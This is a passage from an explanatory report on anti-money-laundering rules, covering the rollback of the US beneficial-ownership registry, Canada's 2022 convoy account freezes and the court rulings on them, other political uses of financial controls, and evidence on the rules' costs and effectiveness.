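Politicians had noticed the complaints. In February 2025 the House voted 408 to 0 to give older small companies until 2026 to file, but the Senate did not pass the bill. On March 26 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all companies formed in the United States from filing. The rule took effect before the public could comment.

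The leading appeals ruling on the Act's constitutionality came nine months later, in December 2025. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, reversed the judge there. According to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025), the court held that the law "facially regulates economic activity", which Congress may do. Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that the court also rejected the claim that the reports were unreasonable searches. The ruling made no immediate difference to Dana, because the Treasury no longer wanted her report, but it would help a later administration that wanted to collect such reports.

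FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that this would free "millions of law-abiding business owners" from a burden without compromising national security. The claim about national security is doubtful. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but American companies are exempt no matter who owns them. A corrupt foreign minister could therefore form a company in Delaware and report nothing to FinCEN.

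Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October. They argue that the rules exempt more than 99.9% of the entities Congress meant to cover and amount to a repeal, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). By FinCEN's original estimate, at most about 33,000 companies would still have to report. The Treasury replies that the Act lets it exempt classes of companies. The Act allows this only where their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators, and only with the written agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The states say that FinCEN did not properly consult either official. They have a strong case, since Congress probably did not intend the exemption power to cover almost every company.

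The states also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the reports Americans have already filed, which it plans to do by February 2027. The Act requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company ends, as davidlopezkurtz points out in *Shall Be Maintained*. When Sidley published *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it could not tell whether the deletion had begun. Deletion is the surest protection against reuse, because later officials cannot search deleted records. It would also make the registry harder to revive, since a later administration would have to collect the reports again.

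### Why bank identity checks survived

Europe's public registers will be hard to bring back, because the Court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation can't override. The American registry would be easier to restore, because the Treasury ended reporting by regulation. The lawsuits mattered mainly because of their timing. The original deadline was 19 days before the new administration took office, and the injunctions kept the reporting requirement unsettled until then. Congress had openly voted for the registry, and officials then removed most of it without another vote, which shows that an agency with broad powers can shrink a regime as well as expand it.

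The same did not happen to bank identity checks, perhaps partly because the customer gets something in return. Dana answered her bank's questions because she wanted an account, and the bank did most of the paperwork. With a registry, she has to do the filing herself and gets nothing for it. Knobel makes a similar point about enforcement. An unregistered company can keep trading and its owners keep their limited liability, so they comply only if they want to or fear a penalty. A bank can enforce its checks by refusing to open the account.

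The law also treats the two duties differently. Under *United States v. Miller*, bank customers have few grounds to object once the bank holds their records. The owners of American companies had to report directly to the government and could sue over their own duty. This difference explains the number of lawsuits better than the reversal, since the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Act. In Europe, the Court objected to public access but left banks' access in place.

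Timing probably mattered more. Congress ordered the bank checks right after the September 11 attacks, and banks then spent two decades building systems around them. Small firms had barely a year to get used to the registry, and no comparable crisis justified it. The 1998 "Know Your Customer" proposal was also unpopular and was withdrawn before it became routine. The Treasury could also give up the registry more easily because banks still ask companies who owns them, although FinCEN eased that requirement in 2026.

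Britain is a useful check on these explanations. Its ownership register remains free and open to the public, and RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* describes continued support from both main parties. British owners get no more in return for registering than American ones would have. But Britain has left the EU, so the Court's ruling doesn't bind it. British companies also report their owners to the office that already collected their annual filings, so for most of them the new duty meant a few more questions on a familiar form.

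## When have financial controls been used against protesters and political opponents?

In February 2022 the Canadian government, without asking a judge first, ordered banks to stop serving people who took part in certain protests. Bankers, police and officials had to explain their actions to Parliament within weeks, and two courts have since examined the order, so the evidence is far better than in most such cases. Authorities in Hong Kong, Nigeria, Russia and the United States have also used financial controls against protesters or political opponents, from both the left and the right.

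AML rules can help a government target protesters and political opponents in four ways. They can supply the legal power to freeze money, the data that identifies people, a criminal charge such as money laundering, or only the trained compliance staff and monitoring software, which the government then directs at a new target under some other law. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent another. Strictly limiting who may search SARs, for example, does not stop a prosecutor from misusing a laundering charge. In Canada, the power to freeze money came from emergency law, and the AML system mainly supplied the staff and software.

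### The convoy

From January 15, 2022, Canada required truck drivers entering the country to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A protest convoy left British Columbia a week later and reached Ottawa on January 28 with hundreds of vehicles. The Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) describes blaring horns, exhaust fumes seeping into buildings, and reports of assault and harassment, though it says many participants were peaceful. Organizers said they would stay until the government dropped all its COVID-19 rules.

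Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the country's busiest, the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, Ontario. Police at Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder.

On February 14 the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before. The Act lets the cabinet issue temporary orders in a national emergency that existing laws can't resolve. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government ended the emergency on February 23.

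### A designation that nobody had to make

The cabinet first banned public assemblies that were likely to lead to a breach of the peace. Joining one, traveling to one or supplying property to the people there became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) then defined anyone who engaged "directly or indirectly" in these activities as a "designated person". No official had to name the people this covered, so banks had to work out which of their customers had done any of these things.

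The order covered banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms. They had to:

1. check continually whether they held a designated person's property
2. stop dealing with that property, and stop providing the person with financial services
3. tell the national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), or the intelligence service about the property and any transactions involving it

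Government agencies could send firms information to help them, and nobody could sue a firm for complying. The order did not require a warrant, notice to the customer or any way to appeal.

In practice, the police chose most of the targets. The RCMP collected names from the Ottawa and Ontario police and from the license plates of trucks whose drivers would not leave, then passed them to the banks. The banks formally made the final decision, as officials insisted, but Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association said it was "very challenging to dispute" what the police sent, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2022).

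Banks also had to identify protesters themselves, using the monitoring they already did for money laundering. They looked for unusual activity, such as large deposits in a personal account that seemed to be used for fundraising, and then considered whether it was connected to the Ottawa protest. Mason explained that AML law already required banks to look for suspicious activity, but the duty to freeze what they found was new. They had little help in deciding whose accounts to freeze. The RCMP told them to "leverage the news" and consult social media.

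Suppose Dana had brought sandwiches to a peaceful protester in Ottawa while others nearby blocked traffic. The Federal Court of Appeal noted that the ban on supplying property covered food and water, so she would have been a designated person. Her bank would have had to freeze her accounts if it had learned what she did.

Philip Lawrence, a Conservative member of Parliament, argued that the immunity clause encouraged banks to freeze accounts, because they could get into trouble for missing a protester but not for freezing the wrong customer's account. Banks file needless SARs for much the same reason. Mason replied that banks are "in the customer business" and had wanted to freeze as few accounts as possible. The numbers support her. Banks also have more reason to avoid a freeze than a SAR, since a freeze can lose them a customer and a SAR only takes some staff time.

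### How many accounts, and for how long

The RCMP sent financial firms information on 57 people and organizations and knew of at least 257 frozen accounts, so some targets must have had several frozen. On February 25 an official put the total at about 260 accounts holding 7.8 million Canadian dollars, according to openparliament.ca (2022). The finance department later told the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency that firms had frozen about 280 financial products, including credit cards and lines of credit, worth about $8 million. A payment company held $3.8 million of that. The six largest banks, which have more than 60 million customers, froze 180 accounts.

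The RCMP also identified 170 bitcoin addresses that had received money from a campaign called HonkHonk Hodl. The campaign had raised 20.7 bitcoin, worth more than $1 million. Police sent many of the addresses to cryptocurrency businesses and told them to stop handling the transactions.

Banks started releasing accounts on February 21 and had released all those frozen under the order by February 24, so no freeze under it lasted much more than nine days. Some accounts were still frozen in March under separate court orders.

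Mason said she knew of no account that a bank had frozen by mistake. This is limited reassurance, because a wrongly identified customer had nowhere obvious to complain. She said such a customer should logically contact the RCMP, but an RCMP witness told the same committee that afternoon that his force was referring people who asked about unfreezing accounts to their banks.

The order also affected people who weren't suspected of anything. If one holder of a joint account was designated, the bank froze the whole account, so a spouse who had stayed at home lost access too. Banks asked the finance department for humanitarian exceptions, and it was still considering them when the government revoked the order. The government later argued in court that exempting joint accounts would have made the freeze easy to evade. That is a reasonable argument against releasing the whole balance, but it doesn't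 justify preventing a family from paying rent.

Many Canadians feared that banks had frozen accounts over small donations. The RCMP denied giving banks any list of donors, and Mason said banks had not used the donor lists that hackers leaked. She thought a small donation was very unlikely to have attracted attention, though a large one made while the order was in force could have.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether a freeze would affect people after it was lifted. Barry MacKillop, a deputy director of FINTRAC, the agency that receives Canadian businesses' reports on suspicious transactions, said there would be "no lasting black mark". Mason said the customer's file would show the freeze and that each bank would decide how to interpret it. Mason's evidence is better because the banks keep the files.

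### "It was their own money"

FINTRAC deals with money laundering and terrorist financing. National Observer (2022) reported that its rules did not cover crowdfunding sites before the emergency. MacKillop told members of Parliament on February 24 that he did not think the donors had been laundering money or financing terrorism. He said people around the world were fed up with COVID-19 and had given small sums of "their own money" to a cause they supported before the government declared it illegal (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #22 for Finance in the 44th Parliament, 1st session*).

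The order required crowdfunding platforms and payment companies to register with FINTRAC if they held a designated person's property. Registration normally takes about 30 days, but the order lasted eight days, so none completed it. MacKillop agreed that these powers played no direct role in ending the blockades, though he thought they might have reminded donors that supporting a blockade was now illegal.

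The government's defense of the freezes did not depend on the money being criminal. Isabelle Jacques of the finance department said they were meant to cut off funding for illegal activity and discourage people from taking part. Michel Arcand, an assistant commissioner of the RCMP, said some protesters had left because they feared a freeze. Others told police that they were home, would not go back, and wanted their accounts released. His colleague Denis Beaudoin added that the freezes would end with the emergency, whereas an ordinary court seizure can last as long as a criminal case.

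The freezes probably persuaded some people to leave. But this evidence comes from the police, and nobody has separated the effect of the freezes from that of the large police operation that began in Ottawa on February 18, in which officers arrested protesters and towed trucks. Elsewhere, police had used ordinary powers to reopen the Ambassador Bridge on February 13, the day before the emergency was declared, after a court granted an injunction. Ontario's attorney general had also gone to court for an order freezing convoy funds, which shows that a judge could be involved at short notice. According to Arcand, the RCMP had not suggested freezing accounts.

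### Opposite conclusions from an inquiry and the courts

The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after each use. In February 2023 the commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, reluctantly concluded that the government had met the Act's very high legal standard, though he said reasonable people could disagree. He also thought most of the individual powers were justified, according to iNFOnews' *Inquiry into Emergencies Act rules measures applied under law were mostly justified*, but he criticized the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen.

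The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and others had meanwhile gone to the Federal Court to challenge the government's use of the Emergencies Act. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify it. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026, according to *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies* (Bronskill, 2026). They found that the protests, though disruptive, "fell well short of a threat to national security".

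Both courts also found that the economic order violated section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The appeal judges reasoned as follows:

1. Section 8 protects privacy and not property. Freezing an account reveals nothing about its owner, so the freeze was not a "seizure". Mosley had thought it was.
2. Making banks give customers' details to the police was a search, because Canadians have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their financial information.
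3. The order "effectively deputized" banks as agents of the RCMP. A search without a warrant is presumed unreasonable, so the government had to justify this one.
4. It could not. Banks needed only a "reason to believe" that someone was a designated person, nobody independent approved the search, and the customer had no way to challenge it. The judges called the use of news and social media to identify people "troubling in the extreme".
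5. The government had milder options. It could have barred police from using the information to prosecute people without a court's permission, given banks a reliable source of names, or set up a review procedure.

The second step is the opposite of the American rule in *United States v. Miller*, under which Dana would have no constitutional claim over records held by her bank. But if the Supreme Court accepts the first step, section 8 would not stop a future government from freezing protesters' accounts without a warrant, provided the banks kept the details from the police. The freeze would still need a valid statute, and other rights might protect the account holders. Saskatchewan's attorney general argued that freezing an account without basic procedural protections denies due process under an older law, the Canadian Bill of Rights. The judges did not decide that question, because no party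 properly before them had raised it.

The government accuses the judges of second-guessing ministers with "20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*, 2026). This objection has some force where ministers had hours to judge whether violence was coming, but much less against the findings on bank data, because drafting a clause on how police may use information doesn't require predicting events.

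On October 22, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two of the groups that had sued. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing deadlines through May 10, 2027, but the Court has not yet set a hearing date.

### What ended and what stayed

The duty to freeze accounts, the duty to report protesters to the police and the immunity for banks all ended on February 23, 2022. The crowdfunding rule returned in April 2022, when the cabinet amended Canada's ordinary AML regulations to permanently require crowdfunding platforms and many payment companies to register with FINTRAC and report to it. The new duty was also broader, because it applied whether or not a platform held a protester's money.

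The case for the change is sound, because these companies move money for strangers and a terrorist group could raise funds through them as easily as a convoy could. But FINTRAC could not point to any laundering in the protest that prompted the rule. The cabinet adopted the permanent rule by regulation, without a new vote in Parliament. American officials had similarly kept their wartime cash reports in place after 1945.

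### Six other cases

The other cases differ from Canada's mainly in what the authorities took from the AML system:

| Case | Target | From AML rules | From other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2019 | Protesters' legal fund | The accusation, and probably the power to freeze | None needed |
| Nigeria, 2020 | Protest organizers | The accusation | A court order under banking law |
| Russia, from 2019 | Alexei Navalny's foundation | The charge, later the power to freeze | Laws against "extremism" |
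| Atlanta, 2023 | Bail fund | The charge | Racketeering law |
| Washington, 2021 | People near the Capitol riot | The data and the staff | None needed |
| US memorandum, 2025 | Funders of political violence | The data | Sanctions law, for the power to freeze |

Spark Alliance raised money for people arrested in Hong Kong's 2019 pro-democracy protests. That November, HSBC closed the account that held the group's donations, saying the activity did not match the purpose the customer had given. This was an ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) reason for closing an account, and the bank denied that the closure was political. In December, police arrested four people on suspicion of money laundering and froze HK$70 million, about US$9 million. Police said some of the money had gone into personal insurance policies.

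If that was true, donors had been cheated, and the police were right to investigate. But the freeze also cut off everyone who relied on the fund for a lawyer. Hong Kong's AML law makes such freezes easy. When a bank reports money as suspicious, police can, without going to a judge, refuse the bank permission to deal with it. The city's highest court upheld that practice in 2024.

**Nigeria.** In October 2020 young Nigerians protested against a police unit notorious for torture and killings. In November the central bank obtained a court order freezing 20 accounts for 90 days. Most of the accounts belonged to people involved in the protests, and some account holders said their banks had blocked them weeks before the order. The central bank claimed that the money might be connected to terrorist financing, and cited its own AML regulations. The court lifted the freeze in February 2021 with the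 central bank's agreement, which suggests that the central bank had little evidence. By then the protests were long over and the freeze had already done harm.

**Russia.** In August 2019, during protests over the exclusion of opposition candidates from Moscow's city election, investigators accused Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation of laundering about 1 billion rubles. Within days, a court froze accounts belonging to the foundation and its regional network. Investigators later reduced the alleged sum to 75 million rubles. The foundation was funded by donations from the public and published investigations of officials' wealth, which gives reason to doubt the accusation.

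A Moscow court banned Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation as "extremist" in 2021. In early 2022 Russia's financial intelligence agency added Navalny to its list of terrorists and extremists. Russian banks must freeze the accounts of people on that list. Prosecutors have since charged people who made small donations to the foundation with financing extremism. The list is an ordinary part of the anti-money-laundering system, and most countries have a similar one. Russia was able to use it against a political opponent just by widening the definition of who belongs on it.

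The Atlanta Solidarity Fund paid bail for people arrested while protesting a new police training center. In May 2023 Georgia police arrested three of its organizers for money laundering and charity fraud. State officials said the fund had supported violence, and some opponents of the center had burned construction equipment. But the expenses listed in the arrest warrants included gasoline, yard signs and COVID-19 tests, and the judge who granted bail said he was not impressed by the case. Prosecutors dropped the laundering counts in September 2024. A year later a judge said he would dismiss the racketeering charges as well, because the attorney general lacked the authority to bring them. The state said it would appeal.

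Prosecutors in the Georgia case didn't need bank monitoring or SARs, so limits on access to financial data would not have prevented it. Laundering charges appeal to prosecutors partly because almost any organization moves money, so they can turn an allegation about what a group supports into one about its finances.

According to the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, Bank of America gave the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area around January 6, 2021, when Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. The FBI had no warrant or subpoena for the list. The majority also reported that FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payment messages for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump". The committee had a political interest in the story, but it quoted the documents.

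The FBI had good reason to act quickly, because rioters had just attacked Congress and the presidential inauguration was two weeks away. But a list of everyone who had bought a meal in Washington was a poor way to find the rioters. A senior FBI official told the committee that he had the list withdrawn from the bureau's systems because it contained no allegation of a crime. Banks can run searches like this because they already employ staff to do so for AML purposes, and American law lets them volunteer information about a possible offense.

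On September 25, 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It directed the Treasury to trace the money behind such violence and to guide banks on filing suspicious activity reports (SARs) about it. Tracing who pays for violence is a normal use of financial data, but the memorandum's description of the threat is a problem. It lists "anti-capitalism" and hostility to traditional views on family and religion among the common threads in the violence. A bank clerk who sees that a customer donates to a socialist group can't tell whether that customer is planning an attack.

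In November 2025 the State Department designated four far-left groups in Germany, Italy and Greece as terrorists, citing the memorandum, and the Treasury added them to its sanctions list. American banks must block the groups' property. Sanctions law has no equivalent list for purely domestic groups, so the government could not simply do the same to an American organization. Banks can also react to a listing by avoiding people who are not on it. In December, Rote Hilfe, a German association that helps left-wing defendants with legal costs, said two German banks were closing its accounts, and blamed the American listing of the German group among the four.

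## Why did the regime keep growing when its measured results were weak?

People usually judge AML rules by the share of criminal money that governments seize. The best-known estimates of that share are very low, but they are also unreliable because each one divides the amount seized by a guess at what criminals earned, which nobody can count.

### How much criminal money governments take

United Nations researchers estimated that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. They reached that total mainly by pooling earlier estimates, so it includes those estimates' errors. Authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit flows, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP*, from the investigative journalism network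 OCCRP, puts the share seized or frozen at about 0.2%.

Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) instead started from a survey. The EU's police agency worked out the share as follows:

1. It asked the offices that recover criminal assets in all 28 member countries what they had seized or frozen from 2010 to 2014. It got figures from 21 countries.
2. It dropped the highest and lowest figures for each year and averaged the rest, which came to about €96 million per country.
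3. That was 0.018% of the average country's GDP. Europol assumed the same ratio for the whole EU, which gave €2.4 billion a year.
4. It divided this by €110 billion, an outside estimate of what illicit markets in the EU generate each year.

The result was 2.2%. Courts finally confiscated about half of that, or 1.1%, though only 15 offices could supply confiscation figures.

Dropping the highest figure made a big difference. Each year, one respondent reported seizing between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. If those figures were comparable with the others, authorities seized at least 4% to 8% of the €110 billion total. They may not be, because offices valued assets differently and some counted only criminal cases. The €110 billion is also uncertain. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*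 reports a later estimate of €92 billion to €188 billion for criminals' yearly profits from nine EU markets.

The harshest estimate comes from Ronald Pol, a longtime critic of the rules. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his calculation that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Pol's $3 billion is close to 0.2% of the UN's $1.6 trillion, so the two estimates may rest on similar seizure data. The $3 billion is also less than Europol's largest respondent reported seizing in any single year, though courts may later return seized money. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Pol (2020) warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings "cannot be definitive".

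Even 8% would be a small share. But Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2020) point out in *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?* that criminals spend most of their income immediately. Much of the money is therefore gone before anyone could seize it. On the other hand, police would have found some of the seized money without help from banks, so not all of the seizures resulted from AML rules.

### What the checks cost

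Most of the cost figures come from businesses with something to gain from them:

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, which sells compliance services (industry surveys) | Financial firms in the US | $25.3 billion |
| LexisNexis | Financial firms in Europe | $83.5 billion |
| LexisNexis | Financial firms in six Asian markets | $1.5 billion |
| The Clearing House, a bank association | Large financial firms worldwide | At least $8 billion |
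| A bank's compliance director, guessing | One major international bank | About $2 billion |
| GAO | 11 US banks of varying size, in 2018 | $14,000 to $21 million each |
| Pol | Banks and other businesses worldwide | More than $300 billion |

Halliday, Levi and Reuter collected the figures from LexisNexis, the Clearing House and the compliance director. They note that consulting firms have an interest in high estimates because they sell ways to reduce the cost. GAO had no such interest, but the 11 banks it studied are too few to give a national total. GAO found that smaller banks generally had higher costs in proportion to their size, according to RegReport's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020).

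Pol concludes that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. That ratio is doubtful, since his cost figure is nearly three times the total of the three LexisNexis surveys, though those leave out much of the world. His claim that the rules cost more than they recover is better supported, since even the Clearing House's cost estimate of $8 billion is well above the $3 billion recovered. But recoveries are a poor measure of whether the rules are worth their cost, just as few people would judge a police force by whether the money it seized covered its salaries.

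### What the seizure figures leave out

Defenders of the rules say their main benefit is deterrence, which seizure figures don't measure. If a dealer gives up a profitable business because he can't safely bank the cash, nobody seizes anything. Professional launderers charge an estimated 5% to 15% of the money they handle, which works like a tax on crime, but nobody knows how much lower that fee would be without the rules.

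Deterrence in one place can also push laundering elsewhere. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research co-written by economist Alessandro Peri on how international rules meant to reduce laundering in one part of the world can make it take hold in another. A country could therefore see a real drop in laundering while the worldwide total fell by much less.

Investigators do use the reports. *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act* describes a GAO survey of six federal agencies, in which more than 72% of staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018 to identify new subjects or expand investigations. American Banker adds that 59% had used them to start or assist new criminal investigations. This is better evidence than FinCEN's surveys, which GAO has called unreliable, but it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the reports.

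Halliday, Levi and Reuter, who studied the system for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), think nobody can calculate its benefits from existing data. They accept that the rules make crime harder and more expensive, and that they produce evidence against particular people. But they found no proof that the rules had reduced crime, and they doubt that any monitoring would have caught the $500,000 or less that paid for the September 11 attacks.

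The lack of data is partly a choice. The IMF, the World Bank and the big finance ministries employ many researchers, but none has made a serious effort to measure whether the rules work. One useful test is "mystery shopping", where a researcher poses as a launderer to see whether a bank objects. Halliday, Levi and Reuter say the official evaluations of countries had never used it.

### Why banks file reports they don't believe in

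Weak results should arguably have led governments to ask for fewer and better reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains with a mathematical model why banks do the opposite. Four assumptions matter most:

1. A bank can never be certain whether a transaction is laundering.
2. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering.
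3. The government doesn't fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.
4. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so investigators can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

The bank therefore files a report whenever:

*chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing*

Suppose a report costs Dana's bank $50 in staff time. The fine for missing a case is $5 million, and the government uncovers 1% of missed cases, so the expected penalty for not reporting a guilty customer is $50,000. The bank will file whenever the chance of guilt is above $50 ÷ $50,000, or 0.1%, so it will report Dana even if it is 99.8% sure she is innocent.

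To see what this does to the value of the reports, suppose the bank sorts a year's transactions into four groups. These figures are invented:

| Group | Transactions | Chance that each is laundering | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Odd | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Slightly odd | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 0.005% | 5 |

The expected penalty decides how many of these groups the bank reports:

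| Expected penalty | Bank files if the chance exceeds | Reports | Laundering cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 100 | 20, or 1 in 5 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 1,100 | 30, or 1 in 37 |
| $500,000 | 0.01% | 11,100 | 35, or 1 in 317 |

Raising the expected penalty from $1,000 to $500,000 leads to 15 more reported laundering cases and 10,985 more reports on innocent transactions. Investigators with time to examine 100 randomly chosen reports would expect to find 20 cases at the lowest penalty but would usually find none at the highest.

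In Takáts's model, a bank facing very low fines monitors no one. With moderate fines, it monitors everyone and reports only the suspicious transactions. If fines are high enough, it reports everything, and prosecutors catch no more launderers than if it had reported nothing. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

The model also implies that governments should lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful. They will then investigate harder, so a bank that misses a case is more likely to get caught, and a smaller fine gives it the same incentive. Congress instead raised fines after September 11. Takáts suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, or charging banks a fee for each report, since every needless report makes the others less useful. The first idea would be easier to win support for, and FinCEN's April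 2026 proposal to protect banks with sound programs from some enforcement is similar to it.

His evidence covers only a few years. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks' filings grew faster after 2001 than before. But prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. That fits the model, but the September 11 attacks also changed what federal investigators worked on, which alone could have reduced prosecutions. Some reports named innocent people. One bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

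Later evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' filings before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the additional reports were not just low-quality ones. This shows that more pressure doesn't always make reports worse. Takáts could still be right, because his model predicts that moderate penalties improve reporting, and Italian penalties may have been in that range.

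The fourth assumption, that someone reads each report as a tip and then acts on it or ignores it, has also become less accurate. American investigators more often search the whole database for people they already suspect, so even a weak report on one of those people is better than none. Agencies that search this way have little reason to complain about too many reports, especially since banks pay to produce them.

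### Why the rules spread to new businesses and purposes

Takáts's model explains why banks file more reports, but not why legislatures kept extending the duty to file. Halliday, Levi and Reuter asked why the system survives despite its weak results, and several of their answers also help explain its growth.

The burden of AML rules is often hard to see. A customer may notice that mortgages take longer than they used to, but she won't know how much of the delay comes from the rules. The people whom the rules hurt most, such as migrants sending money home and small charities, have little political influence. Banks do have influence, but they can tolerate a cost that all their competitors share. Large banks may even benefit, because compliance costs them less in proportion to their size and makes it harder for new rivals to start up.

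But people sometimes object even to a widely shared burden. Public opposition defeated the 1998 "Know Your Customer" proposal, which had a name and a comment period, and which anyone with a bank account could understand. Since then, inflation has pushed far more people's transactions over the cash-reporting threshold without a similar protest. People seem to accept the burden more because they can't see it than because so many of them share it.

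FATF's evaluators have mostly checked whether a country has passed the right laws and set up the right agencies. Halliday, Levi and Reuter found that earlier rounds of evaluations gave "very little emphasis, if any" to whether the laws achieved anything. FATF said in 2013 that it would start assessing effectiveness, but the three researchers saw little serious measurement of it in the round that followed. If evaluators score laws, a government can raise a poor score by passing another law, whether or not crime falls.

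The regime could keep growing because countries always had another law to pass. In an assessment of 29 rich countries, none fully complied with FATF's recommendation on supervising businesses outside finance, such as lawyers and estate agents, and 13 did not comply at all. FATF kept the recommendation as a standard for countries to meet rather than taking these results as a sign that it was unrealistic.

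Large penalties, such as the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012 over laundering and sanctions failures, created a market for compliance consultants, software and training. The businesses in this industry would lose money if the rules shrank. They are also among the main sources of information about the rules, through work such as the LexisNexis surveys. Because the industry grew largely in response to the penalties, it better explains why the rules are hard to cut back than why they began to grow.

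The reporting requirements had no expiry date, so they stayed in force unless Congress repealed them. In 1981, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* said the next two or three years would be crucial, and that Congress should repeal the requirements if the Treasury couldn't show that their usefulness justified their cost. Five years later, GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Treasury still didn't know how much agencies used the Act in their investigations. Congress didn't repeal the requirements, and that same year it made money laundering a federal crime.

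Congress tried again in its 2020 AML law, which required the Justice Department to tell FinCEN how it used the reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported GAO's finding that the department was falling short of this duty. The reporting requirement had no expiry date, so its supporters never needed evidence to win a renewal, and it continued for four decades although nobody had shown what the reports achieved.

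**Scandals led to more rules.** Danske Bank admitted in 2018 that its small Estonian branch had probably laundered tens of billions of euros. A manager had warned the board years earlier, so the problem was not a missing rule about suspicious customers. The EU responded to this and other bank scandals with more rules and a new supervisory authority, which was reasonable if weak supervision was to blame. But many supporters treat scandals as proof that the rules need strengthening and convictions as proof that they work, so no result would count against the rules.

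New Zealand extended its rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2018. Pol told RNZ (2018) that he had found no material difference between countries that already covered these professions, such as Britain, and those that did not, such as Australia, in how much criminal money they intercepted. Suzanne Snively of Transparency International replied that it was unrealistic to expect any rules to stop criminals outright, and that the changes had at least raised awareness of corruption. Both could be right, but awareness is a much smaller benefit than governments usually promise. Australia extended its rules to the same professions in July 2026.

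One reason the regime kept growing is that governments found it useful for goals other than stopping laundering. The United States has used it to pressure Iran and North Korea, and some of the largest penalties, including about $9 billion against the French bank BNP Paribas in 2014, were for breaking sanctions. Tax offices and security agencies also use it for their own purposes. Once banks are checking customers, adding another purpose costs the government very little. This explains the growth in purposes better than any theory about laundering does, because it can be true even if the rules didn't reduce laundering.

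### Customers who cost too much to check

The rules burden some customers more than others. Suppose one of Dana's cooks sends $200 a month to his mother in Somalia through a small money-transfer shop. The shop needs a bank account, and its bank may close that account if checking for customers who might be funding terrorists costs more than the account earns.

De-risking has been common among banks. In a GAO survey of banks that served money-transfer businesses, 40 of the 86 respondents had closed at least one such business's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Common reasons were that the customer hadn't supplied enough information and that compliance costs had made the account unprofitable. Closing an account for the second reason is de-risking by definition. The survey doesn't show how many accounts banks closed or how many of those customers were innocent.

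From about 2012, banks in Britain, the United States and Australia closed the accounts of all businesses that sent money to Somalia, because deciding which ones to trust would have cost too much. Somalis abroad send home about $1.3 billion a year, and up to 40% of families there receive some of it. The closures hurt poor families. They also worked against the purpose of the anti-money-laundering rules, since many people turned to informal money-transfer networks, which officials find much harder to monitor.

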